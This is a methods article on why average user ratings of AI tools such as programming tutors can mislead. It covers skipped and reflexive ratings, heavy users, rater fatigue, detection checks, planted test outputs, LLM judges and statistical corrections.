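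Voluntary ratings can have a very large negative term. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) cite a deployed language model whose user feedback was 34% positive, although an estimated 83% of its answers were satisfactory. They attribute such gaps to dissatisfied users being more likely to click. When hardly anyone rates, *s* is close to 1, so the average shifts by almost the whole difference between rated and skipped outputs. The 83% is an estimate from their earlier publication on their correction method, so the true gap may be smaller or larger than 49 points.

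The share of people who respond doesn't reliably show how large the error in the results is. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) describes a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and bias. In one comparison, a five-day survey with a 25% response rate and a more rigorous one with a 50% rate gave statistically indistinguishable results on 77 of 84 items. But a Belgian health survey with a 61% response rate estimated the share of people in poor health to be 19% lower than a census with 97% coverage did.

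Raising coverage can also increase the other error. According to the National Research Council, Fricker and Tourangeau found in two US household surveys that the people least likely to respond gave poorer data on some questions. Suppose the developer in the first example stops users from reloading to get past the prompt, and all 260 skipped outputs now receive a reflexive 7. The second term disappears, but 445 of the 1,000 ratings are now reflexive, and the recorded mean rises to 5.89. Coverage rises from 74% to 100%, but the error grows from 0.63 to 1.02. In this example, blocking reloads makes the average more accurate only if fewer than 40% of the extra ratings are reflexive.

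### Averages over ratings and averages over users

A few heavy users can dominate an average. Suppose 47 users give 10 ratings each, with an average of 5, and four users give 100 ratings each, all 7s. The four heavy users are 8% of the users but supply 46% of the ratings, so the mean over all 870 ratings is 5.92. If the developer first averages each user's ratings and then averages the 51 results, the mean is 5.16.

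Both figures are correct. The mean over ratings describes the average output, which matters to a company that wants to know how often its assistant gives good answers. The mean over users describes the average person's experience, which matters more to a university deciding whether to give every student a tutor.

Medical statisticians face the same choice when they randomise whole hospitals or villages. In *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022) imagine a treatment that improves an outcome by 5 points in three clusters of 10 people and by 1 point in three clusters of 100. The average effect is 1.4 points if each person counts equally and 3 points if each cluster counts equally. The two averages differ because the effect depends on cluster size, just as the average rating in the earlier example depends on how much a person uses the tool.

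Analysts often handle repeated ratings with a mixed-effects model, which accounts for the similarity among one person's ratings. The model gives heavy users more weight than light users, but not in proportion to how many ratings they gave, so its estimate may match neither the average across ratings nor the average across users. Kahan and colleagues show that in trials like theirs, this weighting biases the estimates of both averages, however large the trial.

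Averaging by user reduces the distortion from heavy users who click reflexively, but doesn't remove it. If the four heavy users in the example would have given an average rating of 5 had they paid attention, the true mean is 5 whether it is taken over ratings or over users. The mean over ratings is then 0.92 too high, and the mean over users is 0.16 too high. If their 7s were sincere, neither mean is too high.

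It is normal for some people to use AI tools much more than others. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that workers at the 95th percentile send six times as many messages as the median worker. If every answer required a rating, they would also see six times as many rating prompts.

Data from Snap, the company behind Snapchat, suggest that the choice of average affects real decisions, though how much is unclear. In *How to Measure Your App*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2020) examined 8,338 results for measures of app performance, such as opening time, from 152 A/B tests. They calculated each result twice, once averaging over all events and once giving every user equal weight. In one test, the improvement was significant when they averaged over events but not when they weighted users equally, because only people with expensive phones benefited and they used the app most.

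About 10% of the results differed in direction or in statistical significance, but only 13 were significant in opposite directions. In the other 826 disagreements, one method gave a significant result and the other didn't. A test at the usual 5% level would produce about 417 significant results per method by chance alone, and the two methods produced 485 and 527. Much of the disagreement could therefore be noise.

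Counting users equally doesn't correct for people who never appear in the data. A one-week test will almost certainly include someone who opens a tool every day but will probably miss someone who opens it once a month. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, show mathematically that heavy users can contribute significantly to the difference between a short test's result and what happens after launch.

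### How reflexive ratings shrink a real difference

Developers often care less about the average than about whether a new version scores higher than the old one. If both versions get the same share of reflexive 7s, the better one still scores higher, but by less than it would without them.

Suppose careful ratings would average 5.0 for version A and 5.4 for version B, everyone rates, and hurried users reflexively click 7 on typical outputs. If a quarter of each version's ratings are reflexive, the recorded means are 5.5 and 5.8. The gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.3 because the reflexive ratings are the same for both versions. In general, if the same share *c* of each version's ratings is reflexive, the recorded gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − *c*.

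Detecting a gap of 0.3 points instead of 0.4 takes (0.4 / 0.3)², or roughly 1.8, times as many ratings if the variance stays the same, because the number required is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the gap. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the conventional 80% chance of detecting the difference, the team needs about 390 ratings per version instead of 220. Both figures are for independent ratings, so the team needs more if a few people supply most of them.

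The variance may change. Adding identical 7s reduces the spread when sincere ratings vary widely and increases it when they cluster around 5. In this example, the team would need about 1.6 times as many ratings if the standard deviation of sincere ratings were 2, and 2.4 times as many if it were 1.

Survey experiments show similar shrinkage. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different texts and compare their answers, and people who don't read the text shrink the difference. Kane (2024), in *More than meets the ITT*, reports that estimates of inattention often range from about 15% to 40% of respondents, and advises researchers to allow for it when choosing a sample size. Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022) repeated earlier experiments online at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and found effects that were on average 73% of their previous size. They suggest that less attentive respondents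 may explain this, though the pandemic changed more than attention. If 27% of ratings were reflexive, the gap between two average ratings would shrink by the same proportion.

People who fail an attention check may still have answered other questions thoughtfully. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment on AI regulation in several countries, about 39% of respondents failed a demanding check. Excluding them made the estimated preferences only slightly stronger, but the increase should have been much larger if they had all answered every question at random. A team that used the failure rate on such a check as its value of *c* would overestimate the shrinkage.

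### When the worse version scores higher

If one version gets more reflexive ratings than the other, the version with the lower true mean can have the higher average rating. The table uses the same two versions, with true means of 5.0 for A and 5.4 for B.

| Reflexive share for A | Reflexive share for B | Recorded mean for A | Recorded mean for B | B's recorded lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5.00 | 5.40 | 0.40 |
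| 25% | 25% | 5.50 | 5.80 | 0.30 |
| 28% | 10% | 5.56 | 5.56 | 0.00 |
| 40% | 10% | 5.80 | 5.56 | −0.24 |
| 10% | 40% | 5.20 | 6.04 | 0.84 |

If 40% of A's ratings and 10% of B's are reflexive, A appears better by about a quarter of a point, even though B is the better version. Collecting more ratings would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer. If the shares are reversed, the team picks the right version but believes the improvement is twice as large as it is.

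One version could easily get more reflexive ratings, for example because its answers are longer. Chance can also cause this imbalance when there are few heavy users. Suppose the 51 users from the earlier example test two identical versions, and the four who always click 7 are assigned by coin flip. There is a 5 in 8 chance that they split unevenly. If three of them land in a group of 25 and one in a group of 26, the means of all ratings in the two groups are 6.15 and 5.57. This gap of 0.58 is larger than the real gap in the table. Averaging each user's ratings first reduces it to 0.16.

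Skipped ratings can make two equally good versions of a tool appear different, even if every submitted rating is sincere. Suppose 80% of each version's answers deserve a 6 and 20% deserve a 2, for a true mean of 5.2. Users of the first version rate every answer, but users of the second reload the page instead of rating half of the poor ones, perhaps because that version loads faster. The first version then averages 5.2 and the second 5.56.

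Xie and colleagues saw a comparable effect in a test of Snapchat's notifications. The change had nothing to do with the app's speed, yet many of the speed measurements moved significantly. The notifications had changed how many people opened the app, and therefore whose phones supplied the measurements, which random assignment can't prevent.

### Why the average can rise as users tire

The share of reflexive ratings may also change over time. A user may read the first few prompts but click through the fiftieth without reading it. If the true mean stays at 5 while the reflexive share grows from 10% to 40%, the recorded mean rises from 5.2 to 5.8. The tool could even get worse without the developer noticing, because if the true mean drops from 5.2 to 4.8 over the same period, the recorded mean still rises from 5.38 to 5.68.

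The best evidence on repeated prompts comes from health and psychology studies in which participants answer the same few questions on a phone or watch, often several times a day. Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, review how the answers change. In a study of 706 American adults who received up to 42 prompts in a week, the time people took to answer fell by 32%, with most of the drop in the first nine prompts. Practice could explain this, since people no longer need to read a question they know by heart. More worryingly, in a second study the share of extremely fast answers, a common sign of carelessness, rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts. In a third, teenagers' reports of their time on social media matched objective measurements less closely as the study went on.

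Cook, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Relationship Between Ecological Momentary Assessment Methods, Sensed Behavior, and Responsiveness*, found a similar decline across nine studies with 454 participants, most of them older adults. Each person's answers to questions about stress, fatigue and mental sharpness varied less in the second half of their responses than in the first, and more of them were close to the person's most common answer. This pattern could come from someone clicking 7 every time or from someone's life settling into a routine.

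Fatigue could set in faster with a rating gate, because none of these prompts blocked anything the participants wanted to do and many of them were paid. The measured changes are small. If the extra fast answers in the second study had all been 7s on a scale where the true mean was 5, they would have raised the average by only 0.1. A rise of half a point would require far more fatigue than that study found in a week, though a student who rates more than 100 hints in a semester sees over twice as many prompts as its participants did.

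Tired users may choose neutral scores rather than the top one. Stone and colleagues describe interviews with people who coped with many months of prompts by answering quickly and more neutrally. On a 7-point scale, this would pull a mean of 5 down towards 4. Stone and colleagues also stress that not every study finds a decline in the quality of answers, and that people sometimes give higher answers at the start of a study for no apparent reason, which would make ratings seem to fall later.

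An average can also rise because the model has improved, users have learned to ask clearer questions, or unhappy users have left. If ten users sincerely give a tool 6 and ten give it 4, the mean is 5.0, and it rises to 5.33 when five of the unhappy users quit. Raters can also lower their standards, as employers did on the online labour marketplace that Filippas and colleagues studied, where rating was voluntary.

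Fatigue particularly distorts before-and-after comparisons. Suppose a team replaces one version with another halfway through a semester, and both deserve a 5. If 10% of ratings were reflexive in the first half and 30% in the second, the old version scores 5.2 and the new one 5.6. If the team instead runs both versions at the same time and assigns users at random, both groups start with the same experience of the prompt. But if one version leads people to use the tool more often, its users will see more prompts and may tire of them sooner.

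## Detecting reflexive and skipped ratings

Unlike an average rating, a tool's logs can often show whether the tool has improved or its users have tired of the prompt. An analyst should look for missing ratings first, because every later check uses only the ratings that users submitted.

### Comparing outputs shown with ratings stored

A coverage audit starts with a list of every output the tool displayed. The analyst matches each output to its stored rating and leaves a blank where there is none. Starting with the list of ratings would hide the unrated outputs. The matching also reveals logging faults, such as a double click that created two ratings for one output.

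Suppose a programming tutor with 50 users showed 1,000 outputs and stored 740 ratings. Its coverage is 74%, as in Siegen, but the missing ratings could be anywhere in the data, so the analyst breaks coverage down by user, task and date.

| Group | Outputs shown | Ratings stored | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five heaviest users | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| Other 45 users | 700 | 620 | 89% |
| Recursion tasks | 400 | 240 | 60% |
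| Other tasks | 600 | 500 | 83% |
| First half of semester | 500 | 372 | 74% |
| Second half of semester | 500 | 368 | 74% |

Coverage barely changed over the semester, so growing fatigue probably didn't cause the missing ratings. A daily breakdown would also reveal a logging fault, which usually causes a sudden drop. Five people account for 180 of the 260 missing ratings, and recursion tasks account for 160. The next step is to check whether those five people also skipped the prompt on other tasks. If they skipped it everywhere, they probably dislike the prompt, but if they skipped it only on recursion, the tutor may be bad at explaining recursion, in which case the average leaves out some of its worst answers.

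If a hard gate blocks a step until the user rates an output, the log can also be checked for users who took that step without rating. Any such case means that the user got round the gate or the gate failed. If a user's last output is unrated, they may have stopped working. On the Siegen data, this check would have separated the students who dodged the question from those who left.

The analyst can then look for a page reload between each unrated output and the user's next request. People also reload pages that freeze, so the analyst needs to compare how often reloads follow unrated and rated outputs. If a reload follows 60% of unrated outputs and 2% of rated ones, users are probably reloading to avoid the prompt. If the two rates are similar, the missing ratings have another cause.

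Finally, the analyst can compare rated and unrated outputs on anything the tool recorded for both, such as answer length or the number of tests the student's program was failing. If the two groups differ a lot, that suggests the ratings don't represent all the outputs. A small difference is only weak evidence that they do, because users may have skipped rating for reasons the tool didn't record.

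### Top scores, spread and runs

Four figures per user help to find reflexive clicks among the stored ratings: the share of top scores, the spread of scores (usually the standard deviation), the longest run of equal scores, and the typical time from display to click. The table shows four invented users who each rated 100 answers.

| User | Share of 7s | Standard deviation | Longest run | Median time to click |
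|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 100% | 0 | 100 | 1.5 seconds |
| Ivan | 95% | 0.7 | 38 | 25 seconds |
| Jun | 20% | 1.6 | 3 | 22 seconds |
| Kira | 14% | 2.0 | 3 | 1 second |

Hana clicks 7 every time without reading, while Ivan reads the answers and likes nearly all of them. Kira clicks at random, but her scores look much like Jun's sincere ones, and only the click times distinguish the two.

Long runs of 7s are weaker evidence of reflexive rating than they look. If Ivan honestly gives 7 to 95% of answers and his ratings are independent, the chance that 20 ratings in a row are all 7s is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. For 100 ratings, the chance is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%.

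These figures apply to a stretch of ratings chosen in advance. Long runs are much more likely to turn up by chance when an analyst searches a user's whole record for the longest one. Ivan has about a 98% chance of producing at least 20 consecutive 7s somewhere in his 100 ratings. Even 100 straight 7s aren't conclusive when a tool has many satisfied users. With 50 users like Ivan, there is a 26% chance that at least one gives nothing but 7s. Honest runs will often be longer than calculated here, because a student working on an easy task may get ten good hints in a row.

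A change within one user's record is more suspicious than a constant habit. If someone's first 30 ratings range from 2 to 7 and the next 70 are all 7s, a sudden improvement in the tutor is an unlikely explanation. Stone and colleagues suggest looking for such shifts in each person's variability when people answer the same questions repeatedly. In the same field, *Investigating dynamics in attentive and inattentive responding together with their contextual correlates* (Vogelsmeier, Uglanova and colleagues, 2024) presents a statistical model that separates careless from attentive answers and tracks how people's attention changes over time. Such a model suits rating prompts better than a permanent label for each user, since a student who usually reads the prompts carefully may click through them on the night of a deadline.

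### Time from display to click

At 240 words a minute, a 120-word answer takes about 30 seconds to read. A user who clicks a rating after two seconds has had time to read only about eight words, so the click did not follow a full reading. The cutoff for flagging reflexive ratings should depend on the length of the answer, because two seconds is enough to read "Yes, that's correct."

Time cutoffs for careless answers don't transfer well, even between surveys. Researchers usually treat an average of under two seconds per question as careless. But *Accounting for careless and insufficient effort responding in large-scale survey data* analyses a survey in which people averaged only 2.08 seconds per question, just above that cutoff. The paper therefore tried a one-second cutoff as well. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* also recommends one second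 per question, for short questionnaires that people fill in repeatedly. After the first few times, people need almost no time to read a rating prompt, so nearly all the time needed for an honest rating is spent reading the output.

A fast click can still reflect a judgement. A glaring mistake in the first line is enough to justify a 1, and a student who learns from the first sentence that the function has no return statement may know by then that the hint deserves a 7. Chatbots tend to display an answer as they generate it, so timing should start when the first words appear. Otherwise, someone who reads along and clicks as soon as the answer is complete will look careless.

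Slow clicks are even harder to interpret. Suppose a student reads a hint, spends five minutes changing the program, tries to submit it, finds the button locked and clicks 7 to unlock it. The time from display to click is over five minutes, yet the student never stopped to judge the hint. A developer can catch some of these cases by also recording when the user first tried the locked button. A rating one second later is probably a response to the lock, although the student may have formed an opinion while editing.

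*A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* (Ulitzsch, Pohl and colleagues, 2021) uses response times to estimate how likely each questionnaire answer is to be careless, instead of applying a fixed cutoff.

### How well these checks work in experiments

The best evidence on these measures comes from surveys in which researchers told some people to be careless. In *Careless responding detection revisited*, Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024) report five such experiments, one of which they set aside because the instructions didn't have the intended effect. In the first, 357 German-speaking conscripts watched a five-minute video of an actor playing a candidate for promotion and rated his personality on 60 statements. A randomly chosen third answered honestly, another third had to behave as if they wanted to finish as quickly as possible without being caught, and the rest did so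 only for the last 20 statements. The second experiment repeated this with 341 other conscripts and different statements.

The table shows how well three of the measures separated careless from careful people. A value of 0.87 means if we pick one careless and one careful person at random, the measure ranks the careless one as more suspicious 87% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Measure | Mixed wording, careless throughout | Mixed wording, careless at the end | One-way wording, careless throughout | One-way wording, careless at the end |
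|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per statement | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.85 | No better than chance |
| Longest run of equal answers | 0.64 | No better than chance | No better than chance | No better than chance |
| Spread of answers | 0.62 | No better than chance | No better than chance | Worse than chance |

An honest person can't agree with every statement in a questionnaire with mixed wording, because some statements describe a trait and others its opposite. With one-way wording, agreement always indicates the same end of the trait, so an honest person can give many identical answers. The difference between the two experiments wasn't statistically significant for any single measure, but the logic applies directly to rating prompts, which are almost always one-way. A 7 always means a good answer, so a person can give a long run of 7s without contradicting themselves.

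A developer could occasionally replace "This hint addressed my problem" with "This hint missed my problem". Anyone who repeatedly agrees with both statements is probably not reading them. But careful users who are used to the normal prompt will sometimes click the wrong end of the scale, so the developer would need to exclude the reversed ratings from the average.

Goldammer and colleagues advise against using the longest run or the spread at all, but their experiments may underestimate how well both work. *Careless Response Processes are Heterogeneous*, a reply to an earlier study by Goldammer's group, objects that the earlier study's instructions encouraged random answers and so didn't produce repetitive carelessness. In the two experiments with conscripts, participants also had to avoid being caught, which discouraged them from giving the same answer 60 times. A student who clicks 7 to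 get back to work has no reason to hide it, so the longest run would catch more reflexive raters in a real tool than it did in these experiments, though it would still flag satisfied users like Ivan.

The measures that Goldammer and colleagues recommend are hard to use with a single rating prompt. The most reliable measure checks whether people answer different questions about the same trait consistently, which requires several questions. Another compares each person's answers with the average answers of careful people. That works if many users rate the same outputs, but a chatbot usually writes a new response to each request.

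Combining time, spread and longest run gave a score of 0.89 in the first experiment, hardly better than time alone. The combination caught 63% of the people who were careless throughout when the threshold was set to wrongly flag 5% of careful people. At those rates, if 100 of a tool's 1,000 users are careless, the check flags 63 of them along with 45 careful users, so about four in ten flags are wrong. The share of wrong flags rises to more than half if only 50 users are careless.

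*Dealing with Careless Responding in Survey Data* (Ward and Meade, 2023) gives separate recommendations for different levels of screening. An AI developer could similarly set a lower standard for reviewing a user's logs than for deleting their ratings. A flag that is wrong four times in ten is accurate enough to prompt a review, but not to justify a deletion.

### Testing whether ratings respond to quality

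A stronger test is whether a user gives worse outputs lower scores. Ada and Ben, the invented students from the discussion of reflexive ratings, both gave a hint a 7, but Ben would have given a useless hint a 1, and Ada another 7. An analyst who knows which hints were useless can tell the students apart by subtracting each student's average score for useless hints from their average for useful ones. Ben's gap would be 6 points and Ada's would be 0.

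Some tools already record clues to quality. In a programming tutor, the obvious clue is whether the student's program passes more tests after the hint. The version of Tutor Kai that Jacobs and colleagues used in 2025 makes this comparison easier. After any code change, it disables the feedback button until the student runs the program again, so every feedback request comes with up-to-date test results.

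A failed test doesn't prove that the hint was bad, because the student may have misunderstood it. A student may also pass because a friend helped. In the Capital-Value task in Siegen, some tests rejected correct programs. Students there also had to rate each hint before submitting the corrected program, so an honest student could give a 6 to a plausible hint and then fail the test.

Edits and repeated requests have similar weaknesses. If a user deletes most of a suggested paragraph or immediately asks the same question again, the output probably fell short. But the user may also have changed their mind, or be asking about a second bug after fixing the first.

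Unreliable clues shrink the gap between a careful user's average ratings for useful and useless hints. Suppose half of Ben's hints are useful, and the test results mislabel 30% of both kinds. The hints labelled useful then average 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.2, and those labelled useless average 2.8, so his gap falls from 6 points to 2.4. That is still easy to distinguish from Ada's 0. But a careful user who gives useful hints a 7 and useless ones a 6 would have a gap of only 0.4, and we would need very many ratings to show that this isn't chance.

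The test therefore works best for heavy users, who also distort the overall average most. For light users, the analyst can instead pool their ratings and group them by how long each took. If ratings made within three seconds are equally high for good and bad outputs, while slower ones are clearly higher for good outputs, three seconds is a reasonable cutoff for that tool.

Expert reviews provide better labels than test results, though fewer of them. In Siegen, experts found wrong suggestions in 16 of the 137 feedback texts they reviewed. If the four heavy raters had rated enough of those texts and enough of the complete and correct ones, comparing their scores for the two groups would have directly tested whether they were judging the feedback. *Evaluating the Application of Large Language Models to Generate Feedback* doesn't report such a comparison.

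### Planting outputs of known quality

If a tool has too few outputs of known quality, a developer can add some. Surveys similarly include bogus statements, such as "I have never used a computer", that almost nobody can honestly agree with.

One planted flawed answer per user isn't enough to identify reflexive rating. Suppose an attentive but generous user overlooks or forgives a planted flaw 40% of the time and gives the answer a 7. This user would give 7s to three such answers in a row 6% of the time, and to five in a row 1% of the time. If the flaws are so subtle that attentive users miss 80% of them, even eight 7s in a row would happen 17% of the time, so the flaws have to be fairly obvious.

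In 2012, the survey researchers Meade and Craig recommended no more than three bogus statements in a questionnaire, but Goldammer and colleagues now recommend at least eight. In their experiments, sets of three statements scored between 0.62 and 0.83 on the scale used in the table above, and sets of eight scored between 0.89 and 0.98. The experiment with eight used different statements and paid online participants instead of conscripts, so the larger number may not explain all of the improvement.

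Language models can produce flawed answers in quantity. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a model insert one error into each of many good answers while changing as little else as possible. It reversed cause and effect, left out a crucial detail, swapped one name for another or inverted a logical condition. The model also estimated how hard each error would be to spot, which would help a developer choose obvious ones. The results still need checking by hand. People who reviewed a sample found that 92% of the altered answers to difficult technical questions were wrong, but only 59% of the altered creative writing had become invalid.

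One example in the study shows why planting errors in a live tool to check users' ratings is risky. The original answer gives a database command that deletes inactive accounts. The altered version leaves out the condition that limits the command to inactive accounts, so it deletes every account. A user who trusted it could lose all their data.

Less dramatic errors can also do harm. A beginner may learn something false from a bad hint or waste an hour on it, and students who trust the tutor most are the most likely to be misled. Phung and colleagues list sparing students from bad hints as one advantage of having experts evaluate the hints first. Trust is also a concern. *Attention checks and how to use them* (2023), a review of similar checks in surveys, stresses the importance of keeping participants' trust and considering whether the checks will make people quit.

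A developer can get most of the benefit without deceiving anyone at work. The safest option is to invite users to a separate session, tell them that some of the answers contain mistakes, and ask them to rate saved outputs. But people who have agreed to evaluate answers will probably pay more attention than they do when a prompt forces them to rate, so a good result in the session doesn't show that their everyday ratings are reliable. In the live tool, the planted output could be useless but harmless, such as a hint that plainly belongs to another exercise, which the tool would replace with the real hint as soon as the user rates it. Users should know in advance that this can happen, and the method should not be used in exams or medical software, where even a short delay could matter.

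### Why disagreement with experts isn't carelessness

It is tempting to skip all this and flag users whose ratings differ from an expert's. The University of Michigan study of programming hints shows how badly that can go wrong. Its 139 pairs of ratings break down as follows:

| | Experts: high-quality | Experts: low-quality |
|---|---|---|
| Student: helpful | 68 | 11 |
| Student: unhelpful | 37 | 23 |

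The 48 disagreements make up 34.5% of the total, and in most of them students rejected a hint that experts approved. If an analyst treated every disagreement as carelessness and deleted it, the share of hints that students rated helpful would rise from 57% to 75%, mostly because complaints had been removed.

The same rule would also favor the users it was meant to catch. The experts approved 105 of the 139 hints, so a student who clicked "Helpful" every time without reading would have agreed with them 76% of the time, compared with 65.5% for the real students.

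Many of the rejected hints had faults that the experts' criteria didn't cover. Phung and colleagues could identify a likely reason for the rejection in 26 of the 37 cases. In ten, the student seemed to want more detailed help. The other 16 hints ignored the student's main concern, repeated earlier hints, dealt with a minor bug when the whole approach was wrong, or didn't acknowledge the student's progress. When the researchers added criteria for these faults, experts rated all 16 hints as low-quality. But the researchers wrote the new criteria with these cases in mind and hadn't yet checked how many good hints they would also reject, which weakens this evidence. The researchers found no likely reason in the data for the remaining 11 cases, so carelessness is possible but unproven.

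The students could also describe what they thought was wrong with their program before requesting a hint, and these notes explained some of the disagreements. An optional comment like this lets an analyst check whether a surprising rating makes sense from the user's perspective.

### Using a language model as the checker

Experts are expensive, so a developer with thousands of ratings may want to have a language model score the same outputs and flag users whose ratings differ from its scores. The evidence suggests that the model would miss some of the most important faults.

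In the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the original answers to deliberately spoiled ones in 97–99% of cases. This result is less encouraging than it first looks, because the model compared the two versions side by side and they differed only in the error.

The researchers then had a second model revise each spoiled answer twice, once with feedback explaining how to fix the error and once without. They selected the cases in which only the revision with feedback fixed the error, so the judge should always have preferred that revision. It did so in 54.6% of 205 cases when the reviser was Gemini 3 Flash, and in 80.9% of 574 cases when the reviser was Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. In the remaining cases, the judge chose the version with the error or called a tie.

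A likely explanation is that a model has trouble noticing errors it couldn't have fixed itself. Mistakes that were too hard for the small model were easy for the judge, while those too hard for Gemini 3 Flash were often hard for Gemini 3.1 Pro too. The judge also seemed to favour improvements in style over corrections to content.

The same problem appeared with complaints from real conversations. The judge preferred the revision that dealt with the complaint in only 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. These figures are less certain because the researchers used the same judge model to decide whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. Its decisions agreed well with human annotators' on the planted errors (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on the real complaints (0.24).

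None of these tests used a model to check users' scores, but they suggest how such a check could fail. Suppose a coding assistant produces a program with a subtle bug. A careful user finds it and gives the answer a 2, while Hana clicks 7 without reading. If the checking model is about as capable as the assistant, it may well miss the bug and score the answer 6. The developer would then flag the careful user and trust Hana, because her rating is closer to the model's.

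A judge can also miss what a particular user wanted. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real complaints, and it classified just under half as applying to anyone who asked the same question. In one of their examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A low rating for the original recipe could be sincere even though a judge would find nothing wrong with it.

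A model is more useful for checking a specific complaint than for guessing what score an answer deserves. The model agreed closely with human annotators on the planted errors when it had a description of the error and how to fix it. If a user gives a program a 2 and writes that it crashes on an empty list, a model can check that claim, or the developer can run the program, but a 2 with no comment contains no claim to check.

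## Correcting the data, and what each correction assumes

An analyst can identify suspect and missing ratings without knowing what the average should have been. Every correction assumes something about scores that nobody recorded, and a wrong assumption can make the average less accurate.

### Removing suspect raters

The simplest correction is to delete all ratings from users who seem to click through the prompt, then average the rest. Jacobs and Jaschke did this with the four heavy raters in Siegen, which lowered the average from 5.54 to 5.05.

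Deleting ratings assumes that they contain no information and that the users who gave them received answers about as good as everyone else's. If those answers were better or worse, deletion replaces measurement error with selection bias.

The four invented users from the discussion of detection show how this can go wrong. Each rated 100 answers. Hana clicked 7 every time without reading, Ivan sincerely gave 95% of the answers a 7, Jun sincerely gave a mix of scores, and Kira clicked at random. Suppose Ivan's scores average 6.85 and Jun's average 5, and Hana and Kira would also have averaged 5 if they had read the answers. The true mean is then 5.46.

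| Ratings kept | Mean | Error |
|---|---|---|
| All four users | 5.71 | +0.25 |
| Without users who gave at least 90% top scores (Hana and Ivan) | 4.50 | −0.96 |
| Without users who clicked too fast to read (Hana and Kira) | 5.93 | +0.46 |

The rule about top scores removes an honest enthusiast and keeps the random clicker, and the error almost quadruples. The rule about click times identifies the right two people, but the average still becomes less accurate because Ivan now supplies half the ratings, and he either received better answers than the others or is easier to please. Removing two people would hardly matter among hundreds of similar users, but in Siegen four students supplied at least a quarter of the ratings.

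Exclusion also tends to remove heavy users, because a long run of 7s looks more suspicious than a short one. A student who gave six 7s and stopped will pass almost any check. The average therefore shifts towards the experience of occasional users, who may have used the tutor less because it helped them less.

Milder reflexive rating stays in the data. If 20% of the ratings behind the Siegen average of 5.05 were 7s that students clicked to get past the prompt, the other 80% averaged only 4.56. An analyst can delete individual fast clicks instead of whole users, which keeps the sincere ratings of users who sometimes clicked reflexively. But the answers whose ratings were deleted may still differ from the rest. The analyst should set the cutoff for fast clicks before calculating any averages, to avoid picking the one that gives the result they want.

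### Averages and medians for each user

Averaging each user's ratings before combining them limits the influence of users who rate often without discarding anyone's ratings, but it assumes that most users' averages are sound. It doesn't help if every user clicks 7 on a quarter of the answers without reading them.

In their study of GPT-4 hints about compiler errors, Pankiewicz and Baker reported each student's median rating. Of the 25 students who rated hints, 56% had a median in the top two categories, "very useful" and "extremely useful", and 20% had a median in the bottom two.

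A median resists reflexive clicks up to a point. Suppose a student thinks every hint deserves a 4 out of 7, but clicks 7 on four hints out of ten to save time. The student's mean rating is 5.2, but the median is still 4. If the student clicks 7 on six hints out of ten, the mean rises to 5.8 and the median jumps to 7, which is further from the student's real opinion.

Medians also hide occasional failures. A student who sincerely gives six hints a 6 and four hints a 1 has a median of 6, the same as a student who gives every hint a 6. A developer looking for harmful answers would need the low scores that the median leaves out.

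Counting each student once also makes the sample small. The 56% is 14 of 25 students, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 37% to 73%. The study assigned 49 beginners to the group with hints. The 24 who left no ratings, some of whom never used the platform, don't appear in any average or median.

### A mixture model for surplus top scores

Statisticians can also try to estimate the share of reflexive ratings from the shape of the data. In 2003 Domenico Piccolo introduced the CUB model, which treats ratings as a mixture of considered and uncertain responses. CUB stands for a combination of uniform and binomial distributions. Iannario (2011), in *Modelling shelter choices in a class of mixture models for ordinal responses*, extended the model to include "shelter choices", where people pick one particular option to avoid a harder choice.

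On a scale from 1 to *m*, the extended model gives the probability of a score *r* as

P(*R* = *r*) = *δ* D(*r*) + (1 − *δ*) [*π* b(*r*) + (1 − *π*)/*m*]

Here *δ* is the share of shelter choices, and D(*r*) is 1 for the shelter category and 0 for every other score. Among the remaining responses, *π* is the weight of the considered part. The uncertain part gives every score the same probability, 1/*m*. The considered part, b(*r*), has a single peak:

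b(*r*) = C(*m* − 1, *r* − 1) *ξ*ᵐ⁻ʳ (1 − *ξ*)ʳ⁻¹

C(*m* − 1, *r* − 1) is the number of ways to choose *r* − 1 items from *m* − 1. On a 7-point scale, b(*r*) is the distribution we would get by tossing six biased coins and adding one to the number of heads. Each coin lands heads with probability 1 − *ξ*, so a small *ξ* means high scores. Software finds the values of *δ*, *π* and *ξ* that make the observed scores most likely.

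*Fitting mixture models for feeling and uncertainty for rating data analysis* (Cerulli, Simone and colleagues, 2022) applied the model to a survey of students at the University of Naples. Among 763 regular users of the university's orientation service, 41% rated its opening hours 7 out of 7. With the shelter set at 7, the estimates were 0.29 for *δ*, 0.69 for *π* and 0.25 for *ξ*. In the model, shelter choices therefore account for 29 of the 41 percentage points, and considered and uncertain responses account for the other 12. Removing the shelter choices would lower the average rating from about 5.6 to 5.0.

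But those 29% may have meant their answer. Regular users knew the opening hours well, and many may have found them convenient. The number of each score could be the same whether 29% of students clicked 7 without thinking, or 29% thought the hours were perfect and the rest had mixed opinions. The model uses only these counts, so it can't show which explanation is right. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the surplus but wouldn't show its cause.

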